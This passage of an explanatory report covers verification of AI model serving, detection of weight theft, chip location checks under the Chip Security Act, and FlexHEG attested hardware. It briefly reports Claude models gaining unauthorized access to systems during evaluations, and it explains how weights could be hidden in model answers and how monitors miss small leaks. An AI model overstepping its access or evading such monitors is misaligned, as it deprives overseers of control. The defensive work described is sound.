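Commercial services usually run a model with floating-point numbers, while FlashProve proves the computation of a version that uses integers. The two versions can give different answers in long texts or when candidate words are almost equally likely, and an honest provider could not then prove the answer it gave. FlashProve also requires the provider to make the model's architecture public, which many developers of closed models would refuse to do.

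Song, an independent researcher, published FlashProve-Next the same month to address these problems. The provider commits to the service it runs, including the weights, number formats, hidden prompts and rules for choosing words. The server runs as usual while extra software records its internal numbers, and another program prepares the proof afterward.

The proof covers a random selection of calculations and word choices. Each sampled calculation starts from the numbers the server actually recorded, so the allowance for rounding can stay small. The default is 105 samples from each of three groups. If half the work in a group were wrong, one attempt would escape with probability

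(1 − 0.5)¹⁰⁵ = 2⁻¹⁰⁵

The number of samples is so high because a provider could keep trying in private until it got a favorable selection. Even after 2⁶⁴ attempts, its chance of success would be about 2⁻⁴¹, less than one in a trillion.

With this guarantee's default settings, a provider could skip just under half the work, or replace just under half the words, in every answer and still pass. Song argues that the usual ways of saving money, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, would affect much more than half. That is plausible, but a customer worried about tampering would want a stricter limit, since an attacker may need to change only a few words. Lowering the limit to 10% requires 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much computation for the proof.

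In a test on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, the system accepted the honest answer and rejected all 13 attempts at cheating, which included altered weights, 4-bit quantization, skipped layers and a changed system prompt. Detecting a changed prompt is useful because a secret prompt edited without approval, as Grok's was in May 2025, would no longer match the commitment.

FlashProve-Next is still far from practical for large models. With 153 samples, a full proof for the small model took about 570 seconds, roughly 103 times as long as generating the answer. Recording the internal numbers also slowed a 4-billion-parameter model by 1% to 13%. Song tested some components on a 30-billion-parameter model, but he used public weights and did not prove a complete answer. To limit the overhead, he suggests proving no more than 1% of answers.

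### Customers, auditors and the public

Statistical tests are the best choice for an ordinary customer of an open-weight model. They don't require the host's cooperation, and the customer can start with results that a company like Moonshot has already published. A company that depends heavily on one host should add private prompts, since the host cannot prepare for them. A customer of a closed model can use the same tests to look for changes over time, but needs hardware attestation, an auditor or a proof to find out what the provider was running in the first place.

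An auditor who holds the weights should rerun a random sample of requests. Each rerun takes little more compute than prefill, and the check can detect subtle compression. It would also help show whether the model in service is the one that outside evaluators tested or a modified version to which their results no longer apply, a question that *AViD Workshop 2026* raises. For a closed model, the developer must give the auditor access to the weights, the hidden prompts and the users' requests, so the auditor would probably have to work inside the developer's systems.

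The public has no such access, so cryptographic proofs suit it best. Proving every answer is too expensive, but a provider could prove a random 1%. At 72 times the cost of prefill, these proofs would add about 72% to the provider's prefill bill. If the provider could not predict which answers it would have to prove, and it replaced 300 answers, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of them would be selected. Someone other than the provider would have to select the answers, and the provider would have to commit to each answer before learning whether it was selected.

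## Detecting stolen weights and rogue copies

Rerunning a service's answers can also help a developer detect whether someone is using those answers to steal its model. A server that runs a model has to send answers to users, so an intruder who controls the server always has a way to get data out. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to detect this kind of theft and calculated how much data an intruder could still leak unnoticed.

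The best time to detect a theft is while the weights are still being copied out of the developer's systems, because a thief with a complete copy can run it without the developer's filters and monitors, on machines that the developer's checks do not cover.

### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

Steganography means hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one. A language model often has several reasonable choices for its next word, so an intruder could use that choice to encode part of a file. If "big" meant 0 and "large" meant 1, each use of either word would send one bit to an accomplice who received the answer and knew the code.

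The main obstacle is the size of the weights. Rinberg and colleagues use the example of a 1 TB model on a service that sends out 1 TB of answers a day. If every byte could carry stolen data, the theft would take a day. If only 0.5% of the data could, it would take

1 TB ÷ (0.005 × 1 TB per day) = 200 days

A theft that takes months gives the developer time to notice, and one that takes years may leave the thief with an obsolete model.

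The one-day figure assumes that the thief can collect everything the service sends. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, estimate that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, 1 TB is the daily reading of 33 million people. They consider a thief who receives the answers sent to 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data:

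200,000 × 30 KB × 0.1 = 0.6 GB per day

A model with 1.8 trillion two-byte parameters takes up 3,600 GB, so stealing it would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. If each account also received one image a day, the time would fall to about four months. Brown and colleagues warn that compressing the weights could shorten a theft from months to days, so a large model is less safe than its size suggests.

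They assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day, which is little more than a guess. On that assumption, a thief would have an 89% chance of finishing a four-month theft but about a 0.2% chance if it took 6,000 days.

### Checking a sample of answers

Rinberg and colleagues' defense uses a separate verification server with a trusted copy of the model:

1. A gateway between the model and its users records every request and answer, along with the seed for the model's random choices.
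2. The verification server picks some of these records at random and runs its copy of the model over each finished answer.
3. For each token, it estimates how likely an honest server would have been to choose that token with the same seed.
4. It flags any token whose likelihood is below a threshold. A flagged token is "suspicious" if the model ranked it among its top few candidates, and "dangerous" if not.
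5. The security team looks for patterns in the flags. It can then slow down a user's traffic, isolate a server or investigate further.

The third step uses Token-DiFR, the scoring method that can also reveal a substituted model. In the team's experiments, rounding differences made more than one token plausible at only about 2% of positions.

This limits how much data an intruder can hide. If the check would accept any of *n* tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ *n* hidden bits. That is zero bits for one acceptable token, one bit for two and three bits for eight. If 2% of positions allow two tokens and the rest allow one, the limit averages 0.02 bits per token. Without the check, an intruder could send any token in the vocabulary, which would carry about 16 bits.

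The team tested four open-weight models with 3 to 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited an intruder to sending less than 0.5% of the maximum amount of information. The paper's claim that the check slows a theft by a factor of more than 200 is based on this result.

The factor of 200 is generous because it assumes that, without the check, an intruder could send any token at all. Such answers would be gibberish, and a simple filter would catch them. The check limits leaks to at most 0.5% of 16 bits, or 0.08 bits per token. In a later experiment on the same model, an attack that kept the text plausible carried only 0.12 bits per token even without the check. The check would therefore slow a careful intruder by much less than 200 times, although Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be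 below the 0.5% limit.

### False alarms

The paper's abstract gives a false-alarm rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The rate applies to each token, so if errors are independent, a legitimate 500-token answer has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm at the higher rate and a 5% chance at the lower one. Even at the lower rate, a busy service would produce too many flags for staff to treat each one as a theft.

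Rinberg and colleagues deliberately let each company decide how to combine the flags. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a way to combine them. Its monitor checks each answer for a mismatch that rounding is unlikely to explain, and keeps a running score of the evidence.

A simplified example shows how the score works. Suppose that 10% of honest answers contain such a mismatch. The score starts at 1. Each answer with a mismatch multiplies it by 5.5, and each answer without one halves it. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is

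0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow. A mathematical result called Ville's inequality then guarantees that the chance of an honest server *ever* reaching a score of 200 is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. If a leak raised the share of answers with a mismatch to 50%, the score would typically pass 200 after about ten answers.

The real monitor also raises the alarm at 200. It allows another 0.5% for the chance that the honest answers used to set it up were unrepresentative, which brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1%. The guarantee holds only while the model, the serving software and the mix of prompts stay the same, so a company would have to recalibrate the monitor after many ordinary updates.

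Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four models, two of which were also in the 2025 study. When the intruder did not know the seed, the monitor detected every simulated leak, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and raised no false alarms. They also tried the 2025 rule as an alarm that went off at the first dangerous token. It missed all of these leaks and went off in every honest series of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed using the rule that way, but the result shows that a company can't use it as an alarm in its current form.

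The new monitor was less successful against an intruder who knew the seed. On Qwen3-32B, it caught a leak of 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it did not detect even a leak of 0.030 bits per token within 250 answers. Reruns of this model disagree with honest answers on 1.65% of tokens, three times as often as for Qwen3-32B, so the extra mismatches caused by a leak are harder to detect.

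At 0.03 bits per token, stealing a 1 TB model would still take about 270 trillion tokens. If a token averages four bytes, that is roughly three years of output from the service that sends 1 TB a day. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in fewer than twenty long answers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not protect such small secrets, so a company that encrypts its weights has to protect the keys in other ways.

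### Trusting the verification server

The whole scheme depends on the verification server being honest. An intruder who took over both the serving machines and the verification server could make the check approve anything. Rinberg and colleagues suggest several precautions:

- The verification server can run simpler code than the main service, because it does not have to answer users quickly. This makes changes to the code easier to review.
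- It can run inside a TEE, though this would leave it open to physical attacks such as TEE.fail.
- Separate teams can operate several verification servers, so that an intruder would have to compromise all of them.
- The server needs to send out little more than its verdicts. The company can restrict its outgoing traffic tightly so that the trusted copy of the weights does not become another target.

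The gateway's records must also be complete, and the intruder must not be able to choose the seeds or predict which answers the server will check. The scheme checks only the content of the answers, so it would not detect someone who leaked data through the timing of the replies or carried away a disk.

Checking a random sample of answers takes much less work than checking all of them. If 1% of answers carried stolen data, a random sample of 12,460 would have a 99% chance of including at least 100 that did. A service that sends 1 TB a day in 2-kilobyte answers sends 500 million answers, so the sample would be 0.0025% of one day's traffic.

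Anthropic, where one author of both papers works, has started to try this. In an October 2026 update to its Frontier Safety Roadmap, it said it had built a prototype that runs on its production service and checks that answers come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun signing all tokens that pass between its internal systems, which exposed one "extremely rare, benign integrity glitch". This fits Rinberg and colleagues' prediction that such checks would find bugs as well as thefts. The update gives no detection or false-alarm rates for the prototype.

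### Limits on outgoing traffic

An intruder has reason to hide stolen weights in a model's answers only if faster ways to send them out are blocked. An intruder could upload a 1 TB model directly in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A company can prevent this by limiting how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights.

Anthropic announced limits on outbound data traffic in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections for models that might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With these limits, the size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief has to move an unusually large amount of data and the system can block traffic when it detects a suspicious volume.

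In the accompanying report, Anthropic described the limits as preliminary and more experimental than its other controls. It expected to tighten them until a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed. It also said it might eventually have to keep weights on air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. Anthropic designed the ASL-3 standard to stop criminals, corporate spies and ordinary employees. The standard's scope excluded states that specifically target the company, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process the weights.

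A limit on outgoing data must be high enough to let customers' answers through. If a service needs to send 1 TB a day, a limit just above that would stop the 13-minute upload, but a 1 TB model could still, in principle, be sent out in a day. Rinberg and colleagues therefore recommend combining limits with verification and blocking any outgoing message that does not correspond to a user's request.

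It is unclear whether Anthropic's limits were stricter by late 2026. The company substantially rewrote the policy behind ASL-3 in February, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In its October roadmap, Anthropic promises protections "at least as rigorous" as the existing ones but does not mention limits on outgoing traffic. It removes some details from the public version to avoid helping attackers, so the omission does not mean it dropped the limits.

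In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some models in isolation "in the near future". It had put less effort into the physical security that such environments would also need.

RAND's 2024 study of weight security defines five levels for judging these measures, from stopping amateurs to plausibly stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable state agencies. Rinberg and colleagues want their scheme to help companies move from the third level, which should stop cybercrime groups and insiders, to the fourth, which should stop most standard operations by leading state agencies. The levels measure how hard the weights are to steal, so they don't help estimate the chance of finding a copy afterward.

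### Finding a copy that is already running

A rogue copy on unregistered hardware cannot produce the attestation report that the developer's machines can, unless the thief also has a stolen attestation key. The missing report exposes the copy only if someone asks for it. A bank that buys access to a model could require a report from its supplier, but a criminal group using a stolen model itself would not have to show one to anyone. Similarly, a service that releases decryption keys only to approved machines does not stop a thief who copied the weights after decryption and so does not need a key.

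If a suspected copy is publicly available, the developer can try to identify it by statistically comparing its answers with those of the genuine model, as customers do to detect a substituted model. The developer is better placed to do this than an ordinary customer because it has the genuine weights. However, Rinberg and colleagues point out that such tests show only that two sets of answers are statistically similar.

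A model distilled from another model's answers can resemble it without anyone having copied the weights, so similar answers do not prove that weights were stolen. American security agencies accused six China-based companies of distilling Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Different answers do not rule out theft either, because fine-tuning a stolen copy would change its answers.

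Searching widely would also produce false accusations. If a developer tested 5,000 innocent services with a method that wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would expect to flag about 50. Testing behavior is therefore more useful for following up a specific suspicion than for searching the internet.

A watermark in the weights could provide stronger evidence. Brown and colleagues made tiny changes to one layer of a model to record 128 bits, such as the time and the server or data center where that copy was running. Adding the watermark took 0.1 seconds on an A100. They could still read the whole message after fine-tuning the model on 1.2 million tokens, a fairly short run. They did not test whether the watermark would survive a deliberate attempt to remove it.

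Reading this watermark requires the weights themselves. If a stolen file appeared online or the police seized a server, the watermark could show where the theft took place, which the copy's behavior cannot. It would not help if the developer could only send prompts to the copy. A disadvantage is that every server would hold slightly different weights, so the developer would need a separate reference hash for each one.

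Cloud companies might be able to help detect stolen models because large models need a lot of hardware. Just holding a 1 TB model takes at least 13 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and a thief who doesn't own them has to rent them. A cloud company could verify the identity of anyone renting that many. Rinberg and colleagues also recommend identity checks, but for the AI company's own customers, partly to stop one person from collecting answers through many accounts.

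These checks would show a cloud company who was renting its GPUs but not what they were running, and many legitimate customers rent the same hardware. The checks would probably be most useful once a developer had traced a suspicious service to a particular host, because investigators could then use them to identify the customer. They would not help against a thief who owned the hardware, such as a state.

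### Public evidence of rogue copies

People have run leaked models without permission. Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but they spread online in March 2023. In January 2024, a model called "miqu" appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that it answered much like Mistral's models. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. Both leaks came from people with authorized access, and the copies were easy to find because someone had published them.

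An AI system copying its own weights would be different from someone stealing them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet. These incidents show that models can act outside their intended limits, but they are not evidence that a model has made a rogue copy of itself.

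A stolen copy that the thief kept private would probably not appear in the public record, and a company that discovered a theft might not have to announce it. California's SB 53 requires a company to report exfiltration to the state only if it leads to death or injury. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader definition of a critical safety incident that would include any unauthorized exfiltration of a covered model's weights.

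## The Chip Security Act: attestation of where AI chips are

Anyone running a large stolen model needs powerful chips, and so does a government training its own models. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers bring many in anyway. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported chips to come with a way to check that nobody has diverted them.

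Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the usual smuggling route to China. A shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. In *The Chip Security Act*, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which is the campaign arm of an American AI safety organization and supports the bill, cites an estimate that 140,000 chips reached China this way in 2024.

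### What the bill would require

Eight House members from both parties introduced the bill in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). One of them, the Democrat Bill Foster, had first planned to go further and stop unlicensed chips from starting up, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version of the bill on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Under this version, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. In June, Bill Huizenga, the bill's main House sponsor, proposed adding similar text to the annual defense bill. His *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) limits the requirement to data-center products and exempts chips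 inside the United States.

The department could accept any of these mechanisms:

- periodic audits or inventories at the place where the chips are supposed to be;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another organization the department considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks that time a signal between the chip and a trusted server;
- any other method that can show with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip.

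In the bill, "attestations" are the companies' statements, not signed reports from machines. Only the location checks resemble the remote attestation described earlier. The department could choose not to require those checks, so calling the bill a tracking mandate is a little misleading.

The audits have an obvious weakness. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner who knew the date could move things before the inspectors arrived. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, also compares the deadlines with those in the 2025 bill:

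| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Security mechanisms for exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting diversion or tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |

After that assessment, the department would have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, and it could decide not to. The stronger mechanisms might therefore arrive as late as four years after the bill became law, though the department could move faster.

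Huizenga's June text weakens an important reporting duty. The March text required the final rule to make companies tell the department whenever a check failed to confirm that a chip was not in a forbidden country, but under the June text the rule "may" include this duty. A smuggler would probably disconnect the chip, so the main sign of trouble would be a chip that doesn't respond to a check, and without the duty a company could choose not to report it. The June text also lets the department waive any of the requirements if they burden American competitiveness too much, among other conditions.

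Both supporters and opponents talk a great deal about kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. The June text says that nothing in it directs the department to require a mechanism that hinders a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area.) This clause does not stop a manufacturer from adding a kill switch, so the Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes too far when it quotes the same clause from the earlier bill and concludes that the law would explicitly forbid kill switches. A similar clause covers location checks that need physical changes to the hardware, so any required check would have to use features that the chips already have.

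The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security would do the work. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bureau would need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. That is a small staff for chips spread around the world, so the bureau would have to rely heavily on what companies told it.

### Status in early December 2026

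The bill was not law on 5 December 2026, but it was close. Lawmakers had been trying since July to add three China-related measures to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections. The last approval needed came from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported his support on 3 December without naming the measures.

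The Chip Security Act is one of three chip measures in the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The others are the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. The article is from a small outlet that relies partly on Bloomberg, but it matches November reports that named the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills under consideration. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law if it stays in the bill. Congressional leaders had not yet released the final text, which could differ from both the March and June versions.

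### Measuring distance by delay

GPS is a poor way to locate a chip in a data center. As AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains, the signals often cannot get through the walls, and an attacker can fake them. The usual proposal is to time a reply instead:

1. A "landmark", a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a nonce and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the nonce with its attestation key and sends it back.
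3. The landmark stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. It works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most

200,000 km/s × 0.010 s = 2,000 km

there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip can't be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, whose southern tip is nearly 2,000 km away. A cautious checker would allow for radio links, which carry signals at close to 300,000 km per second. The limit would then be 1,500 km, which still rules out both.

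An indirect cable route, a busy network, the time the chip takes to sign, and an owner who holds the reply back can all add delay, which makes the chip seem farther away than it is. The chip could seem nearer only if its reply travelled faster than light or left before the challenge arrived, and it can't prepare a reply in advance because the nonce is unpredictable. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one shows very little, since a nearby chip on a congested network would also reply slowly.

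The chip signs each reply with its attestation key because timing alone shows only that some nearby device answered. Without a signature, a smuggler could leave a computer in Malaysia to reply on behalf of a chip in Shenzhen. If that computer has to forward each challenge to Shenzhen for signing, the extra distance delays the reply. The check fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, as TEE.fail did with Intel processors.

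One landmark puts the chip somewhere inside a circle, and several landmarks put it where their circles overlap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* describes using a dozen or more landmarks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund expects the result to be accurate to about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, that the result is accurate to about 20 miles at best.

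Twenty miles (32 km) corresponds to a round trip of only 0.32 milliseconds, so that level of accuracy requires a landmark very close to the chip. The accuracy a checker needs depends on the location. A rough limit is enough in Singapore, but Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply within about 1.4 milliseconds to rule out the chip being in China.

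IAPS estimates, according to Transformer, that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. That cost is very small compared with the value of the chips. A demonstration on NVIDIA's H100 used Google cloud servers, so some of the landmarks may not need to be built.

### NVIDIA's position and its own software

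In 2025 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. But in December 2026 he acknowledged to senators that computers containing NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China, as Faisal reports.

Nvidia already has software that can help locate its chips. It announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 as a way for customers to monitor their GPUs across data centers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the software combines routine server data with communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs.

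On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the free software, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mostly rent out GPUs. NVIDIA also announced a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. NVIDIA gave no start date for the software requirement.

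This is a real change, but a private rule like this applies only to the companies NVIDIA deals with. A shell company that plans to disappear has little reason to install the software, and a buyer in China has no reason to install it. The bill would add legal penalties and also apply to other chip designers.

Foster says that NVIDIA had earlier agreed in private that chip tracking was technically feasible. In November 2026 he told *MIT Technology Review* that when he discussed safeguards with the company's representatives, they reacted by saying "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) reports that Foster said they never put this in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

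Foster is a sponsor of the bill and is recalling private conversations, so his account alone is not strong evidence. It is believable, though, because NVIDIA announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement less than three weeks later. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as saying that location verification by software was "technically feasible to develop". That does not mean it would work against determined smugglers, and NVIDIA declined to tell Reuters whether Fleet Intelligence could prevent smuggling.

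### Arguments over tracking

The sponsors' main argument is that the government can't enforce its export rules if it loses track of the chips after the first sale. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund adds that location checks could lead to more exports. It argues that the government now has to choose between blocking sales to countries with a smuggling problem and accepting that some chips will end up in China. The June text gives this argument some support, because under it the Commerce Department would consider looser export rules for chips that have security mechanisms.

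The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include NVIDIA, opposes the bill. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in asking for a full feasibility review before any legislation, and in March 2026 it called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The Action Fund replies that the industry opposes deployment and then cites the lack of deployment as evidence that the technology won't work.

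The published demonstrations were small, so it was fair to call a worldwide system "untested." Calling it "infeasible" is harder to defend now that the association's best-known member requires some customers to use software that measures communication delay. The trade groups also objected that many data centers have no outside network connection. The bill addresses this by allowing audits and company statements instead.

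The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory mechanisms could give attackers new ways into the chips. The Action Fund responds that a software update using the chip's existing attestation functions would create no new *hardware* vulnerabilities. That may be true, but new software that answers messages from outside can have flaws of its own. The severity of the risk would depend on the design, which the department has not yet chosen.

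The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also considers delay measurements complex and often unreliable for finding a precise location. This matters less for the bill, which requires knowing only whether a chip is in a forbidden country, not which building it is in. The Center's strongest objection is that a chip's location does not reveal who controls it. A server in Singapore might belong to Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or a Chinese shell company might be using it to train a model. A company in China can also rent chips abroad over the internet without moving them. A location check would not detect this, but the AI Overwatch Act addresses the loophole.

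NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to be cautious about location checks. After Chinese authorities questioned the security of its chips in 2025, the company insisted that they contained no kill switches or backdoors (hidden ways in). Transformer notes that location checks need neither, but foreign customers may not believe this and could turn to competitors such as Huawei.

### What a chip's location leaves open

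The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that the bill "verifies where chips are, not what they compute". The group means this as reassurance about privacy, but it also limits how much the check can help secure AI models. A chip in an approved data center could run stolen weights, or a model with its safety filter removed, and still answer every challenge correctly. The signature proves which chip replied but does not cover the weights, the system prompt or the serving code.

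Location records could still help once someone had traced a rogue copy to a particular data center. The June text would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a record of each exported chip's location and user. The record would not include chips in the United States. To learn from a chip what it had been running, investigators would need hardware that attests to its computations, as the FlexHEG proposal describes.

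## Attested AI chips for international agreements: the FlexHEG proposal

A location check shows where a chip is, but governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI work would also need to know what each other's chips were doing. Suppose the United States and China agreed to deploy their most powerful models only with certain safeguards. Each would want evidence that the other was complying, but neither would let the other's inspectors copy its weights, code or military data.

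Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, argue that ordinary inspections could reveal the technology that states are competing over. A neutral body that every major power trusted with full access would solve this, but it would be extremely hard to create. They instead propose building the trusted inspector into the hardware, in a design published in June 2025 and called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Companies could use it too, but within one country a regulator can often rely on cloud companies to report what their customers do. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, therefore expect its most distinctive advantages to come from use between states.

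### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs produce reports about themselves, whereas a FlexHEG adds a separate *guarantee processor* between the AI chip and everything else. This processor can access all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip, so it can record what the chip does, encrypt the data and sign statements about the chip's work.

A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. If someone tries to open it, a circuit erases the secrets inside, including the signing key. The circuit could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses in it. Petrie and colleagues keep the circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

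Each side also has to be sure the other has not hidden a backdoor in the device. The designs and source code would therefore be public, and experts could take sample devices apart to check that they match what was published.

The guarantee processor would accept new rules only if an agreed group had signed them. That group could be just the chip's owner or, in an international agreement, a large majority of the member states. Devices might have to install an update every three months or so to keep working.

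### Checking a claim and enforcing a rule

With verification, the operator uses the device to back up a claim about what its chips have done. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10²⁴, 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁴ operations to training one model. Their guarantee processors can add up these figures and sign a statement that the total is below 10²⁵, without revealing the exact total or the code. The operator could still break the agreement, but it could not then produce the statement.

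With enforcement, the guarantee processor blocks work that breaks the rules. For example, it could halt a training run at 10²⁵ operations. An owner could also lock its own chips into a rule for a fixed period, which would let a government make a promise it could not secretly withdraw.

Enforcing a rule requires stronger hardware than verifying compliance with it. As Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, verification works if tampering with a large number of devices would leave traces. For enforcement, the enclosure must disable the chip before an attacker gets past the guarantee processor. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cared about getting caught could break open the enclosure and use the chip in violation of the rule.

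David Dalrymple, who devised FlexHEG, originally wanted chips to apply agreed rules automatically and report nothing to anyone. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that early versions probably could not do this. A chip cannot detect its user's intentions, such as whether someone searching for software vulnerabilities plans to repair or exploit them. Many safety requirements are also too vague for a chip to check. Petrie and colleagues therefore treat verification as a full alternative to enforcement, and they accept that early devices would need occasional physical inspections.

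### One workload certificate, step by step

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes how a chip could record its own jobs in a signed record called a workload certificate. The certificate relies on *secure boot*, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software. That software then monitors whatever the operator runs.

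Imagine a data center with 10,000 chips that serves an approved model, and an inspector who checks it every month:

1. The operator loads a job and declares whether it trains a model or runs one. The declaration also states where in memory the weights and data lie.
2. The system software examines the code and the movement of data to see whether the declaration is true. Chips that train a model together repeatedly combine their results, for example, so the declared weights should be part of that exchange.
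3. The software writes a certificate. In a simple version, this contains hashes of the weights, code and data, and the number of chip-hours used. The software signs it with a key that the operator cannot read.
4. The software adds one to a counter in protected storage.
5. At the end of the month, the inspector collects the certificates, checks the signatures and asks for the counters with a fresh nonce. If a counter shows 412 and the operator has handed over 411 certificates, one is missing.
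6. The inspector compares the models with the approved ones and adds up the chip-hours.

In a 30-day month, the data center's total capacity is

10,000 chips × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

If the certificates account for only 5.4 million chip-hours, 1.8 million are missing, equal to 2,500 chips running for the whole month. The operator might say that those chips were idle or broken, but would have to show it. If they had instead run a secret training job at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, they could have done about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a quarter of the amount above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk.

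Suppose the operator retrains the approved model to remove a safeguard and serves the new version. If the operator declares the new weights truthfully, their hash will not match the approved one. The chip-hours alone would probably not reveal the change, because fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

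A dishonest operator could leave the approved weights in the declared place and run altered ones from elsewhere in memory, perhaps disguised as ordinary data. The certificate would still contain the right hash. Only the check in step 2 could expose the substitution, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such disguises as an unsolved problem. Until someone solves it, certificates will be much more useful for detecting honest operators' mistakes than deliberate cheating.

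Certificates also cover only the chips that the inspector knows about. A secret data center would produce no certificates, so the inspector needs a way to track chips from factory to disposal, perhaps with the help of location checks.

### Six layers, in case the chips lie

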